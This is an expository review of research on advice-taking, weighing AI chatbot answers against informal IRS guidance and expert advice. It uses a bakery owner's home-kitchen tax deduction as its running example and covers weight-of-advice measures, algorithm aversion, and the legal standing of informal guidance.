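# How people weigh AI answers against informal advice from regulators and experts

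## The situation and how researchers measure advice-taking

Research on advice-taking examines how people change their answers after hearing someone else's. Psychologists have run controlled experiments on this since the 1990s, mostly with human advisers, and researchers who study how people use computers have since applied the same methods to advice from AI systems. People now consult both kinds of adviser, as when someone gets a cautious, non-binding answer from an official or a professional, isn't sure how much to rely on it, and asks a chatbot the same question.

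The owner of a small bakery, for example, wants a tax deduction for the home kitchen where she tests recipes. She phones the tax office and describes the kitchen, and an official tells her "that should generally be fine". The official has not seen her accounts, and advice given over the phone does not have the force of law. That evening she asks a chatbot about the same deduction, and it says yes. Because the two answers agree, she is more confident in the claim than she was after the call. How much more confident she should be depends partly on where the chatbot got its answer.

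Few experiments reproduce this sequence. Most of the evidence comes from simpler experiments in which one adviser gives one clear answer, so applying it to the bakery owner means extrapolating.

### The judge-advisor system

The simpler arrangement is the judge-advisor system. *Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) describes a person who makes a first estimate, receives a recommendation, and then makes a final estimate, which may match the first. Researchers call this person the judge because he or she makes the decision.

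*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) describes a typical experiment. In it, 27 students estimated the airline distances between sixty pairs of European capitals. For each pair, a student typed an estimate and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 7. The screen then showed an estimate from an adviser who had supposedly ranked seventh out of 100 in an earlier round, and the student gave a second estimate and confidence rating. The adviser did not exist, and a computer produced the advice by shifting the student's first estimate up or down by between 5% and 75%. This let the researchers control exactly how far the advice was from that estimate.

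"Advice" is a loose term here. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, point out that in most such studies the judge sees another participant's opinion, which, unlike the tax official's advice, nobody offered in order to help.

To put a number on the adviser's influence, researchers usually compute the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

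Suppose the bakery owner guesses that she can deduct $100 a month for the kitchen. An adviser says $200, and she settles on $130. She moved $30 of the $100 between her guess and the advice, so the weight is 30/100, or 0.3. The weight would be 0 if she had stayed at $100, 0.5 if she had settled on $150, and 1 if she had accepted $200.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) repeats an older warning that a mean weight of advice can hide a mixture of strategies. If seven people in ten ignore the advice and the other three adopt it outright, the mean is 0.3, although nobody moved 30% of the way. Some people also move away from the advice, which makes their weight negative. Many researchers set these negative weights to zero, which biases the results towards finding that people take advice, as Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) observe in *A meta-analysis of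 the weight of advice in decision-making*.

### Why people move only part of the way

Studies usually find that people shift about 20 to 30% of the way towards the advice. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, take that range from an experiment that Harvey and Fischer published in 1997, and later authors have repeated it many times. The range may be a little low, because Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, or a shift of 39%. They also found signs that studies with small effects had gone unpublished, so the true average could be lower. Both estimates are below 0.5, the weight that makes sense when two people are about equally good at a task and make their errors independently. Psychologists call this shortfall egocentric discounting.

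Judges in the pooled data moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. When judges knew little about the adviser, they moved 35% of the way on questions with one definite answer, such as the number of coins in a jar, and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as a stock forecast. A tax question that an official has just answered with "generally" probably feels more like the uncertain kind, which would put the bakery owner among the people who rely on advice most, though this is a guess from other settings.

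Yaniv and Milyavsky favour the explanation that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's. If so, people should stop favouring their own number once they lose their special access to the reasons behind it. Trouche and colleagues tested this prediction. In the first of their four experiments, 99 Americans estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each of their answers again next to another participant's. For one country, the researchers presented the participant's real answer as the other person's and an arbitrary number as the participant's own. About three quarters did not notice. These participants still leaned towards the number they believed was theirs, even though any reasons they had once had supported the other one.

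The remaining possibility is that people invent reasons for any number presented as their own. Trouche and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main cause, because time pressure did not reduce the discounting in a further experiment, even though it left people little time to invent reasons.

Anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting number, is another possible explanation, but anchors typically wear off fast, and discounting survives even when people do several other tasks between the first estimate and the advice. People also often think too well of themselves, but that can't fully explain discounting either. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, had 89 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers of differing skill. In the second of two experiments,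 the researchers told participants how accurate they and each adviser had been, but participants still gave their own judgments too much weight.

*Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (2018) attributes advice discounting to people's confidence in their first decision combined with low trust in the advice. Trouche and colleagues suggest that, more fundamentally, people are wary by default of what others tell them, since others' interests rarely match their own exactly. On their account, expertise and good arguments can both overcome this wariness. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (2022) notes that these explanations can all be partly true. If wariness explains much of the discounting, the bakery owner's two advisers are the sorts most likely to overcome it, because one is a tax official and the other is a chatbot that will keep producing arguments for as long as she wants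 to read them.

The 20 to 30% figure also shouldn't be applied to her directly, because it describes people who had formed their own view before the advice arrived. By the time she opens the chatbot, her "first answer" is mostly the official's. Yaniv et al. (2012) found that people without a prior opinion weighed other people's opinions with little bias.

### Yes-or-no questions

"Can I deduct this?" has no distance to measure, so researchers count changes of mind instead. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran the judge-advisor steps with yes-or-no questions. Their participants read, for example, the profile of an American worker, predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, rated their confidence, read an AI's prediction with a short explanation, and answered again. They used three measures that recur across the field:

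- The switch fraction is the share of cases in which people change their first answer to match the AI's.
- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of correct AI advice that people adopt after first giving the wrong answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of correct first answers that people keep when the AI's advice is wrong.

The switch fraction alone can mislead, because two people can have the same one even if one of them is better at judging when the AI is right. Suppose two people each disagree with an AI on 20 questions, and the AI is right on 12 of them. Both switch to the AI's answer 11 times, for a switch fraction of 0.55. The first person switches on 9 of the 12 questions where the AI is right and 2 of the 8 where it is wrong, which gives a RAIR of 0.75 and an RSR of 0.75. The second switches on 6 of the 12 and 5 of the 8, which gives a RAIR of 0.50 and an RSR of about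 0.38.

In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, participants who saw a single AI that was right 70% of the time looked more like the second person. Besides incomes, the questions covered whether a defendant would reoffend and whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again.

| Task | Switch fraction | Correct AI advice adopted (RAIR) | Correct first answers kept (RSR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
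| Reoffending | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Dating | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.56 |

On the income task, people adopted 59% of the correct AI advice that contradicted them. They also gave up 51% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, which is the clearest form of overreliance. On the dating task, the two rates were nearly equal.

### What happens to the measures when the advice agrees

None of this covers the bakery owner, whose chatbot agreed with the official. If her first estimate is $100 and the advice is also $100, the denominator in the formula is 100 − 100 = 0, so the weight of advice is undefined. If she then answers $100 again, she may have ignored the advice or followed it completely, and researchers can't tell which from her answer. *Belief Revision and Delusions* (2012) gives this reason for dropping the 2.33% of answers in which the advice matched the first answer, and Trouche and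 colleagues dropped 2% of their trials for the same reason.

Small shifts can also produce large weights when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the first estimate is $100 and the advice is $102, moving to $101 gives a weight of 0.5, and rounding up to $105 gives 2.5. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) handles this in two ways. One summary includes only the rounds in which the advice was at least five units from the first estimate. The main estimate for a single source of advice uses least squares to fit one weight to all rounds. Before the result is limited to between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to averaging the individual weights, with each round counted in proportion to the square of the gap between the advice and the first estimate. A round with a gap of 2 therefore counts 1/625 as much as a round with a gap of 50. Both methods are reasonable for studying disagreement,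 but they discard or nearly discard the rounds in which the adviser said what the judge already thought.

The yes-or-no measures have the same gap. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on reliance on AI and tabulates the eight possible combinations of first answer, advice and final answer. It marks RAIR and RSR "not applicable" for the four in which the person and the AI agree from the start. An older scoring method includes those four, and it labels a person who was wrong, got the same wrong answer from an AI and stuck to it as overreliant. The AI didn't change that person's answer, though it may have changed how sure they were.

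Researchers who want to see the effect of agreement therefore have to look at confidence. In the distance experiment, Schultze and colleagues found that when the advice was closest to a student's own estimate, the student kept that estimate about 80% of the time. Measured by the weight of advice, the students had ignored the adviser. But their confidence rose, and it rose most for the nearest advice, with the gain disappearing once the advice was some 35 to 40% away. A second experiment, on the calories in food, showed the same pattern. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* (2022) uses probabilities that people assigned to all the possible answers, which can show a narrower range even if the best guess stays the same. Advice from a good adviser who largely agreed barely moved the best guess but significantly raised confidence. These studies directly test agreement between a person and one adviser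 on a number, whereas the bakery owner has two advisers who agree on a phrase.

Average confidence is a less precise measure. Among Tsuchiya and Baba's participants who saw one AI on the dating task, it rose from 3.50 to 3.81 on a scale from 0 to 6, but that average includes both questions on which the AI agreed and questions on which it didn't.

Researchers can also ask people to rate their trust in a source, meaning how reliable they believe it is. Trust doesn't always match reliance, which is what a person does with the advice. Raees and Papangelis note that people can place high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them, without having properly assessed its advice. Their later behavior may be a better test. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (2024) studies which adviser people choose to consult, and that choice can show an effect of agreement that wouldn't appear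 as a change in their current answer.

### Three things agreement might change

When the chatbot says yes, the bakery owner may become more confident that the deduction is allowed. An experimenter could measure the change by asking her for a probability after the phone call and again after the chat.

She may also come to trust the official more. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) propose that people who never find out the right answer judge an adviser's accuracy by how often the adviser agrees with their own opinion, and that they give agreement more weight when they were already confident. If people treat agreement with a chatbot in a similar way, the chatbot's agreement would raise her trust in the official. The effect might not show until next year, when she phones the same office about a delivery van and doesn't check the answer.

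The official's "That should generally be fine" could mean yes, or it could mean that most people's test kitchens qualify and hers might not. After the chatbot's plain yes, she may remember the call as a yes too. Her interpretation of the official's words is separate from her confidence in the answer, since she could be nearly certain that the official meant yes and still think that officials are sometimes wrong about tax. To measure her interpretation, an experimenter would have to ask her how likely it is that the official, shown her accounts, would approve this particular deduction. The judge-advisor experiments described above did not need this question because their advisers gave numbers or a plain yes or no.

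The three can move together, and a single confidence rating would not distinguish them, but they lead to different mistakes. If she is too confident in the answer, she may lose the deduction and perhaps face a penalty. If she is too sure of what the official meant, she won't ring back to ask which kitchens the word "generally" excludes. She may also not look hard at the chatbot's reasoning. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people who agree with an AI's conclusion can scrutinise its reasoning less. If the chatbot had assumed that she uses the kitchen only for the bakery, when her family also eats breakfast there, she could easily miss the error.

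## What informal guidance is and how far one may rely on it

When the bakery owner phoned, she got informal guidance, which is an explanation of the rules, given by an official or agency, that does not have the force of law. Many people use such guidance. *Non-Experts' Impressions of Informal Tax Guidance* (Cauble, 2026) cites official figures for the 2023 filing season, when staff at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, answered about 9 million phone calls and people used its online question-and-answer tool about 1.3 million times. US tax is a useful case because lawyers can say fairly precisely which kinds of guidance a taxpayer can hold the agency to.

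### From statutes to phone calls

Tax statutes have the highest authority. The Congressional Research Service's *Reliance on Treasury Department and IRS Tax Guidance* (2025) sorts most of what ranks below them into three groups. Treasury regulations carry the most weight of the three. Taxpayers may rely on final and temporary regulations, but on proposed ones only if the text expressly allows it. The rulings, procedures and notices that the IRS publishes in its weekly Internal Revenue Bulletin come next. For instance, a revenue ruling applies the law to one set of facts, and taxpayers whose facts are substantially the same may rely on it. The third group is called "unpublished" guidance because it doesn't appear in the Bulletin or the Federal Register, though it includes forms, instructions and booklets that anyone can download. Taxpayers generally can't rely on it in a dispute.

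Even a regulation is valid only if a statute authorizes it. In 2024 the US Tax Court held that the Treasury had no authority to issue a regulation that changed an effective date Congress had written into the law.

An agency's answer to one person can also bind the agency if that person asks formally. *Exceptional Cases* (Cauble, 2025) describes the procedure for a letter ruling. The taxpayer writes to the IRS, sets out the facts of a transaction, argues how the law should apply to it, and pays a fee. If the IRS agrees, she can generally rely on the ruling, provided that she disclosed every relevant fact and carries out the transaction as described. If the transaction was already complete when she asked, the IRS may revoke the ruling retroactively and collect the tax, although the ruling may still protect her from penalties. For a test kitchen, getting a ruling would probably cost more than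 the deduction saves.

The phone answer belongs at the bottom, along with the IRS's online tool, the Interactive Tax Assistant (ITA). The ITA asks a fixed series of questions and then gives an answer. Zelenak points out in *The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance* that a printed decision tree could do the same job. According to Blank and Osofsky's *Automated Agencies*, the IRS built the original version in 2008 for its own phone staff, who had been giving inconsistent answers from printed booklets, and opened a public version two years later. Someone who phones the IRS and then checks the answer with the ITA may therefore go through much the same decision tree twice.

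Professionals use informal guidance too. Cauble asked 143 tax preparers which sources they would consult on a client's question, and 85 named the IRS website or other informal IRS guidance without being prompted. Only about 4% said they typically use IRS booklets alone, so most preparers do consult other sources. Still, an official, an accountant and a chatbot trained on agency web pages could all be repeating the same text.

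### Simplexity

Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, law professors who have studied automated guidance across the US federal government, call the typical weakness of informal guidance "simplexity" (Blank and Osofsky, 2025, *Simplexity*). It occurs when the government explains the law clearly and simply without pointing out the underlying complexity or changing the law to remove it. The term doesn't cover simple answers to simple questions, such as the ITA's correct statement in April 2020 that the deadline for tax returns had been postponed to July. The problem arises when the answer depends on disputed law or on a person's circumstances.

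Agencies have reasons to keep guidance short, and qualifications are an obvious thing to cut. The Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires clear and concise communication with the public. Officials also told Blank and Osofsky that longer answers go unread, and one said testing had shown that "people don't read and they don't want a lot of content".

In one of their examples, which Cauble retells, a recent graduate with a job at a large company asks the ITA whether she could deduct the cost of an MBA. One of its questions is whether the expenses relate to "a trade or business or employment already established" when the studies began. She has a job, so she clicks yes. After some further questions, the tool displays an answer that reads as though the MBA is deductible. A later line in the same answer states that, under the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017, employees can no longer deduct educational expenses.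 Because she is an employee, the law clearly bars the deduction, but she could easily close the page believing that she can take it.

*Automated Agencies* gives an earlier version of the example, in which a car salesman wants an MBA so that he can become a manager. The ITA's answer is that he can deduct the cost. Blank and Osofsky object that the IRS has often challenged such deductions in court, with mixed results. They cite decisions from 1983 and 1988 that refused the deduction and others from 1977 and 2005 that allowed it. The 2017 statute has since made this dispute moot for employees, but the example still shows how simplexity makes unsettled law look settled.

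Simplexity can also cost people money they were entitled to keep. In another of Blank and Osofsky's examples, a hypothetical user asks about the cost of a home health aide, and the ITA answers that it is not a deductible medical expense. Cauble calls this arguably incorrect, given the user's unusual circumstances. Blank and Osofsky suspect that the IRS settled for answers that are right for most taxpayers and wrong for some. If they are right, the tool's "no" means much the same as "generally no", but the user can't tell, because the tool leaves out the "generally" that the bakery owner's official included.

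### What a wrong answer costs

Informal guidance does not change the tax owed. If an auditor decides that the test kitchen doesn't qualify, the bakery owner must pay the tax with interest, whatever the official told her.

The harm from wrong advice depends on when the taxpayer asked for it. Someone who enrols in an MBA because of a promised deduction has spent money she might otherwise have kept. The bakery owner already has her kitchen, so if she gets wrong advice at filing time, she owes the tax she would have owed anyway, plus interest and any penalty. Cauble thinks this view can be too strict, since a person may have spent the tax she thought she had saved and be unable to undo it.

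Mistakes in the other direction are harder to notice. If the official had wrongly told her that the kitchen didn't qualify, she would have overpaid and might never have found out. If she found out after the deadline for amending her return, the bad advice would probably not get her more time. In *Tallon v. United States*, a federal court refused an extension to a taxpayer whom an IRS agent had misinformed.

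Most errors in the taxpayer's favour are never discovered either. For the 2017 tax year the IRS audited 0.3% of returns that did not claim the earned income tax credit, a benefit for lower-paid workers, and 1% of those that did. Most taxpayers therefore have little to judge an adviser by except whether the adviser agrees with them, as Pescetelli and Yeung describe.

Penalties follow different rules, because they depend partly on how the taxpayer behaved. Blank and Osofsky, in *The Inequity of Informal Guidance*, see almost no protection from penalties for people who follow informal guidance, while Cauble sees some. They seem to differ partly because they have different defences in mind. A taxpayer accused of negligence can argue that she had a "reasonable basis" for her claim, but she must base it on a closed list of authorities that leaves out the ITA and the IRS website. She can also argue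 that she had "reasonable cause" and acted in good faith. That defence depends on all the facts, which can include her reliance on informal guidance.

Relying on informal guidance does not count for much if the taxpayer should have known better. In *Sadberry v. Commissioner* (2004), a lawyer told the Tax Court that he had relied on the instructions to a tax form. The court thought that a man with his training should have sought professional advice instead of guessing. A court might be more sympathetic to someone without legal training.

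The form of the advice also matters. Under section 6404(f) of the tax code, the IRS must cancel a penalty caused by its staff's erroneous written advice if the taxpayer asked a specific question in writing, supplied adequate and accurate information, and relied on the answer. For advice given over the phone, the IRS "may" grant relief under its internal manual, but does not have to. Staff consider whether the taxpayer took ordinary care, whether the IRS had given the correct information elsewhere, such as on a form, and what documents the taxpayer can produce. The bakery owner, who has only her memory of the call, would be in a weak position. The IRS's FAQ pages have somewhat firmer standing, because the agency announced in October 2021 that relying on them can support a reasonable-cause defence.

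| Source of the answer | Can the taxpayer hold the IRS to it on the tax owed? | Does it help against penalties? |
|---|---|---|
| Final or temporary Treasury regulation | Generally yes, if the regulation is valid | Yes |
| Revenue ruling | Generally yes, if the facts are substantially the same | Yes |
| Letter ruling | Generally yes, after full disclosure and before the transaction | Yes |
| Written reply to a specific written question | No | Yes, if the taxpayer gave adequate and accurate information |
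| IRS frequently asked questions | No | Can support a reasonable-cause defence |
| Phone answer | No | The IRS may grant relief |
| IRS booklet, form instructions or ITA | No | May count as one factor |
| Commercial chatbot | No | No, according to Zelenak |

English law gives people more scope to hold an agency to its word. A clear official statement can create a "legitimate expectation", which the courts may protect if the authority later goes back on it, but the conditions are strict. In the 1990 *MFK Underwriting* case, which concerned informal assurances from the tax authority, the court required the statement to be clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualification, and the taxpayer to have disclosed all the facts. The bakery owner would meet neither condition, because "generally" is a qualification and the official never saw her accounts.

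Some scholars would like US law to move a little in this direction. Blank and Osofsky propose that people should be able to hold an agency to automated statements that are the same for every user, and to cite any automated answer as a defence against penalties. They would not let people hold the agency to answers that depend on what the user typed in, because the agency has less control over those. Cauble doubts that this distinction works for the ITA. The IRS wrote every question and every permitted reply, so it can foresee each answer the tool will give, and users have more reason to trust an answer that seems to fit their case.

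But Cauble also thinks it would be awkward to bind the agency to its guidance. Some people would get better tax treatment than the law allows, and a few would misread the guidance on purpose. For example, the ITA lists artificial teeth as a deductible medical expense. An aspiring model who wanted them only for looks might claim the deduction while suspecting that the guidance wasn't meant for cases like hers. Cauble thinks that full reliance is probably untenable, but that allowing none is unfair to people who acted in good faith.

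### Where the ambiguity comes in

Emma, the US immigration service's chatbot, can give answers that imply exceptions without naming them, as the official's "generally" did. Emma interprets questions typed in users' own words and matches them to stored answers. When Blank and Osofsky asked whether permanent residents can leave the country for eight months, Emma answered that a trip of under a year "usually does not affect your permanent resident status".

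That is correct, but an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence required for citizenship. The warning was on another web page, behind a link that did not look important. A careful reader who noticed "usually" would still have missed the problem, because the word qualified an answer about residence and the risk was to eligibility for citizenship.

People seeking informal guidance may also leave out relevant facts. A letter ruling protects only people who disclose everything relevant, but a caller mentions what seems relevant to her, and the bakery owner may not have thought to say that her family eats breakfast in the kitchen. People also sometimes state a legal conclusion as if it were a fact. In another of Blank and Osofsky's examples, the parents of a college swimmer ask the ITA whether her scholarship is taxable. The offer letter requires her to stay eligible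 for swim meets and says she may have to help with fundraising. When the tool asks how much of the scholarship was payment for required services, the parents choose "All", and the tool answers that the scholarship is taxable. But a 1977 revenue ruling treats an athletic scholarship as tax-free if the university won't cancel it when the student is unable to take part. The parents thought they were describing the letter, but they were answering a technical question, and they probably got it wrong.

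Officials can also answer questions outside their own area. If the bakery owner had asked the tax office whether the same kitchen needed a food licence, a friendly "probably not" would have come from someone with no authority to decide. She may also forget that an answer was hedged, and by evening tell the chatbot that the tax office had said yes.

People often misunderstand informal guidance even with the exact words in front of them, as Cauble's survey of 2,191 US adults shows. Each person read one of four stories about a taxpayer, together with an extract from a real IRS booklet, screenshots from the ITA, or an invented conversation with the IRS helpline, which made twelve groups. The share whose reading conflicted, or might have conflicted, with the law ranged from 29% to 95% across the groups. Among these people, 53% to 75% per group were very or extremely confident in their reading,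 compared with 53% to 76% of those who had probably read the guidance correctly. In this survey, a person's confidence was a very poor indicator of whether they had understood the guidance.

People's conclusions also depended on how they received the guidance. In one of the stories, a man with breathing difficulties leaves town on his doctor's advice to escape wildfire smoke, and wonders whether he can deduct the trip. The case law is unclear. The IRS booklet rules out trips for the general improvement of health, even when a doctor recommends them. The ITA's questions cover that point only if users first say that the trip is primarily for medical care. Of the people who read the booklet, 77% concluded that he could not deduct the cost, compared with 53% of those who went through the ITA's questions. A disagreement between sources may therefore come from how they present the law and not from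 the law itself.

This is direct evidence of how lay people read official guidance, although the taxpayer was imaginary and no money was at stake. Respondents did not get a second answer from an AI, so the survey can't show how agreement between the two would have affected their confidence.

### Disclaimers

A warning may not make clear to readers what it means that an answer is not binding. The ITA's warning states that its answer is not "written advice in response to a specific written request" within the meaning of section 6404(f). Cauble, in *Disclaimers*, calls the wording cryptic. A reader who looked up the section would learn that the tool's answers don't trigger automatic relief from penalties, but not that she still owes the tax if the answer is wrong.

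The IRS does not use disclaimers consistently. Its tool for the earned income tax credit has a much plainer notice that the agency does not guarantee accuracy and accepts no liability. Many of its booklets, including the one on medical expenses, have no disclaimer. Cauble suggests that people who see disclaimers everywhere may think they can rely on a document that has none. An obscure disclaimer could also mislead, since some readers will ignore it and others will assume it rules out more than it does.

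She also asked respondents what would happen to the taxpayer who had followed the guidance. When the guidance had been too generous, between 36% and 49% expected no penalty, depending on the story and the channel. That is generally too optimistic, although some of these taxpayers might get relief. When the guidance had been too strict, between 48% and 62% wrongly expected the taxpayer to get extra time to correct the return.

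The ITA's disclaimer had little visible effect. Only a few people mentioned it when explaining their answers, and one of those seemed to just assume there was one. Two others noticed it and still expected the IRS to grant extra time. One respondent concluded that a tool whose makers won't stand behind it is "no better than just googling it". Cauble did not compare versions with and without a disclaimer, so the survey doesn't show whether a clearer one would work.

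### The standing of an AI answer

Googling a tax question or asking a chatbot leaves a person with even less legal protection. Zelenak takes it as obvious, without citing a case, that nobody will ever be entitled to rely on a wrong answer from ChatGPT, either for the tax owed or for relief from penalties. He must be right about the tax owed, since even the IRS's own informal answers can't change it. There may be slightly more doubt about penalties, because the reasonable-cause defence depends on all the circumstances, and a saved chat might at least show that someone had tried to get the answer right. It would be unwise to count on that after *Sadberry*.

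An agency's chatbot also differs from a commercial one in that agency lawyers clear the text that tools like Emma display, whereas ChatGPT composes its own. Zelenak reported in 2025 that no federal agency was yet using generative AI to answer the public's questions in this way, which he attributed to fear of embarrassment. He argues that people forgive a general-purpose chatbot for inventing a tax rule but would not forgive the IRS for doing so.

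He does not think the lack of protection matters much in most cases, because a person who gets a correct answer doesn't need it. He asked ChatGPT whether someone who sold magazine subscriptions should have received a particular tax form, a question the ITA did not cover, and it correctly gave the $600 threshold that then applied. That is a fair argument for questions with a definite answer that anyone can look up. It is weaker for the bakery owner, whose official said "generally" because the answer depends on the kitchen. Her chatbot may well be right, but even if it agrees with the official, she cannot hold the IRS to what she was told on the phone. To get an answer she can hold it to, she would need to ask the IRS in writing and mention the breakfasts.

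## How much weight an AI answer gets compared with a human one

Legally, a phone call to the tax office counts for slightly more than a chat with ChatGPT, but people may not weigh the two answers that way. Researchers usually test this by giving some people advice from an AI and others advice from a human, then comparing how far each group moves toward the advice. Because nobody in these experiments hears from both, the results show only how the bakery owner might treat each adviser alone.

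This research predates chatbots. The early studies were about "algorithms", which could mean anything from a statistical formula to the average of a few hundred people's guesses. They produced two results that seem to contradict each other.

### Aversion and appreciation

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of how people choose between a statistical model and a human forecaster. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They read data such as real applicants' test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful each applicant had turned out to be. The model made the same predictions from the same data. Some people first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw how accurate each one was, while others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions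 or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants.

People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, but the group as a whole chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. In two of the studies, people ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Seeing the model perform made them less likely to choose it there too, even though their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

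Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. They argue that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. In the first study, people who had seen no predictions rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's predictions. People's confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 among those who had not seen their own errors and 2.47 among those who had, a smaller difference that could easily be due to chance.

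Many later papers cited this work as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that people who hadn't yet seen the model perform either preferred it or had no clear preference. The researchers therefore tested how people treat an algorithm's advice when they know nothing about its record. In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, were shown an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. The estimate was the average of 415 earlier guesses and was almost exactly right. Since averaging is a simple algorithm, the researchers could truthfully tell some people that the estimate came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among people told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those told it came from earlier participants.

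Logg and colleagues call this preference "algorithm appreciation". They found it again when people forecast the popularity of songs and guessed who would find whom attractive. They also asked 199 researchers to predict the outcome of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected people to give more weight to human advice.

Part of the apparent conflict comes from people's attachment to their own judgment. In another of the 2019 experiments, 88% of people chose to bet on an algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, because in the last of the 2015 studies people chose between the model and a stranger, and those who had seen the model's errors still turned away from it. The two findings are compatible if people start out fairly well disposed to algorithms and become less so after seeing them fail. Audits are so rare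 that the bakery owner will probably never find out whether the chatbot was right about her kitchen. She may therefore keep her initial good opinion of it on tax, unless she has caught it in mistakes about something else.

Logg and colleagues also tested 70 people who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts for their jobs. These professionals and 301 members of the public estimated probabilities, such as the chance that Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The public gave more weight to the "algorithm" than to human forecasters. The professionals gave little weight to either, so the result doesn't show that experts reject machines in particular. When the advice came from the "algorithm", the professionals ended up less accurate than the public. An accountant who checks a tax question with a chatbot may behave like these professionals,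 but the bakery owner is closer to the public.

### Changing only the label

Everyone in the photograph experiment saw the same number, so differences in the quality of the advice can't explain why the "algorithm" had more influence. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) used this design on a larger scale, with more than 1,100 online participants. People judged which period a painting came from, which city a photograph showed, whether an internet comment was sarcastic, or whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. The researchers made the advice by averaging the answers of about 50 people. They told everyone it was 80% accurate, and varied only whether it had a human or an AI label and icon.

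| Task | Answers changed after "AI" advice | Answers changed after "human" advice | Which participants expected to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 52.3% | 46.0% | AI |
| Cities | 54.5% | 48.2% | AI |
| Income | 47.5% | 41.8% | AI |
| Sarcasm | 34.0% | 39.8% | Humans |

The label made a difference of about six percentage points, in the direction that matched people's beliefs about the task. But people who changed their answers changed them by similar amounts under both labels. Vodrahalli and colleagues propose that people first decide whether to use advice and then decide how far to move, and that the label affects only the first decision. If they are right, a lower average weight for one adviser may mean that more people ignored it, while those who used its advice moved just as far.

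The link with prior beliefs is somewhat uncertain. When the researchers told people that the advice on paintings was 65% or 95% accurate, belief in the source no longer consistently predicted its use. They also asked 37 dermatologists whether they would biopsy skin lesions shown in photographs, this time with advice from a real AI model. The dermatologists changed about 30% of their answers whether the advice was labelled as AI or human. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The supposed human adviser was also a stranger, whereas doctors usually get advice from colleagues they know.

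Zhang (2023) ran a similar test with a chatbot in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*. In the test, 118 students at the University of California, Berkeley answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects. For each question, they gave a probability to every option, saw an answer from GPT-3.5, and revised their probabilities. Some students believed the answers came from an "AI chatbot", and others believed they came from an "expert".

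The label made no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. Among students who saw answers without written reasons, the "expert" label lowered the weight of advice by 0.027, but the estimate's uncertainty ranges from a fall of about 0.14 to a rise of about 0.09. Zhang calculates that detecting an effect of the size measured would take about four times as many students. The unnamed "expert" may also have seemed less impressive than a real one would.

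The students learned the correct answer after every question, so the study also shows how they reacted to mistakes. Under either label, they gave more weight to an adviser whose earlier answers had been right. Whether the latest answer was right seemed to matter more when the adviser was labelled a "chatbot". This fits the idea that people judge machines more harshly, but the finding comes from an exploratory analysis.

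### Accountants and linguists

Swider's *CPAs vs. AI Tax Advisors* describes the experiment closest to the bakery owner's situation. The 302 participants were Americans who had run a business or expected to. They read about Alex, a self-employed web developer who buys lunch at a café during video calls with clients and wants to deduct the cost. Alex asks either a certified public accountant (CPA) or an AI chatbot. Both give the same reply: the law does not address clients who attend virtually, this is "a gray area", and the meals are deductible or, for half the participants, not deductible. A separate group saw no adviser's opinion.

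Participants rated how likely Alex was to rely on the advice, from 0 to 10. The average was 7.52 for the accountant and 6.94 for the chatbot. That gap is real but small compared with the effect of the adviser's conclusion.

| Advice | Expected reliance on the accountant | Expected reliance on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The meals are deductible | 8.86 | 7.77 |
| The meals are not deductible | 6.20 | 6.05 |

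People expected Alex to rely more on welcome advice, regardless of its source. The accountant's advantage also looked larger when the answer was yes, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Participants then predicted what Alex would do, on a scale from −10 (certain not to claim) to 10 (certain to claim). Without advice, the average was 3.97. A yes from the chatbot raised it to 6.63, and a yes from the accountant raised it to 7.97. A no from the chatbot lowered it to −1.80, and a no from the accountant lowered it to −2.03. The chatbot's no therefore had nearly as much effect as the accountant's, even though participants expected Alex to claim when there was no advice.

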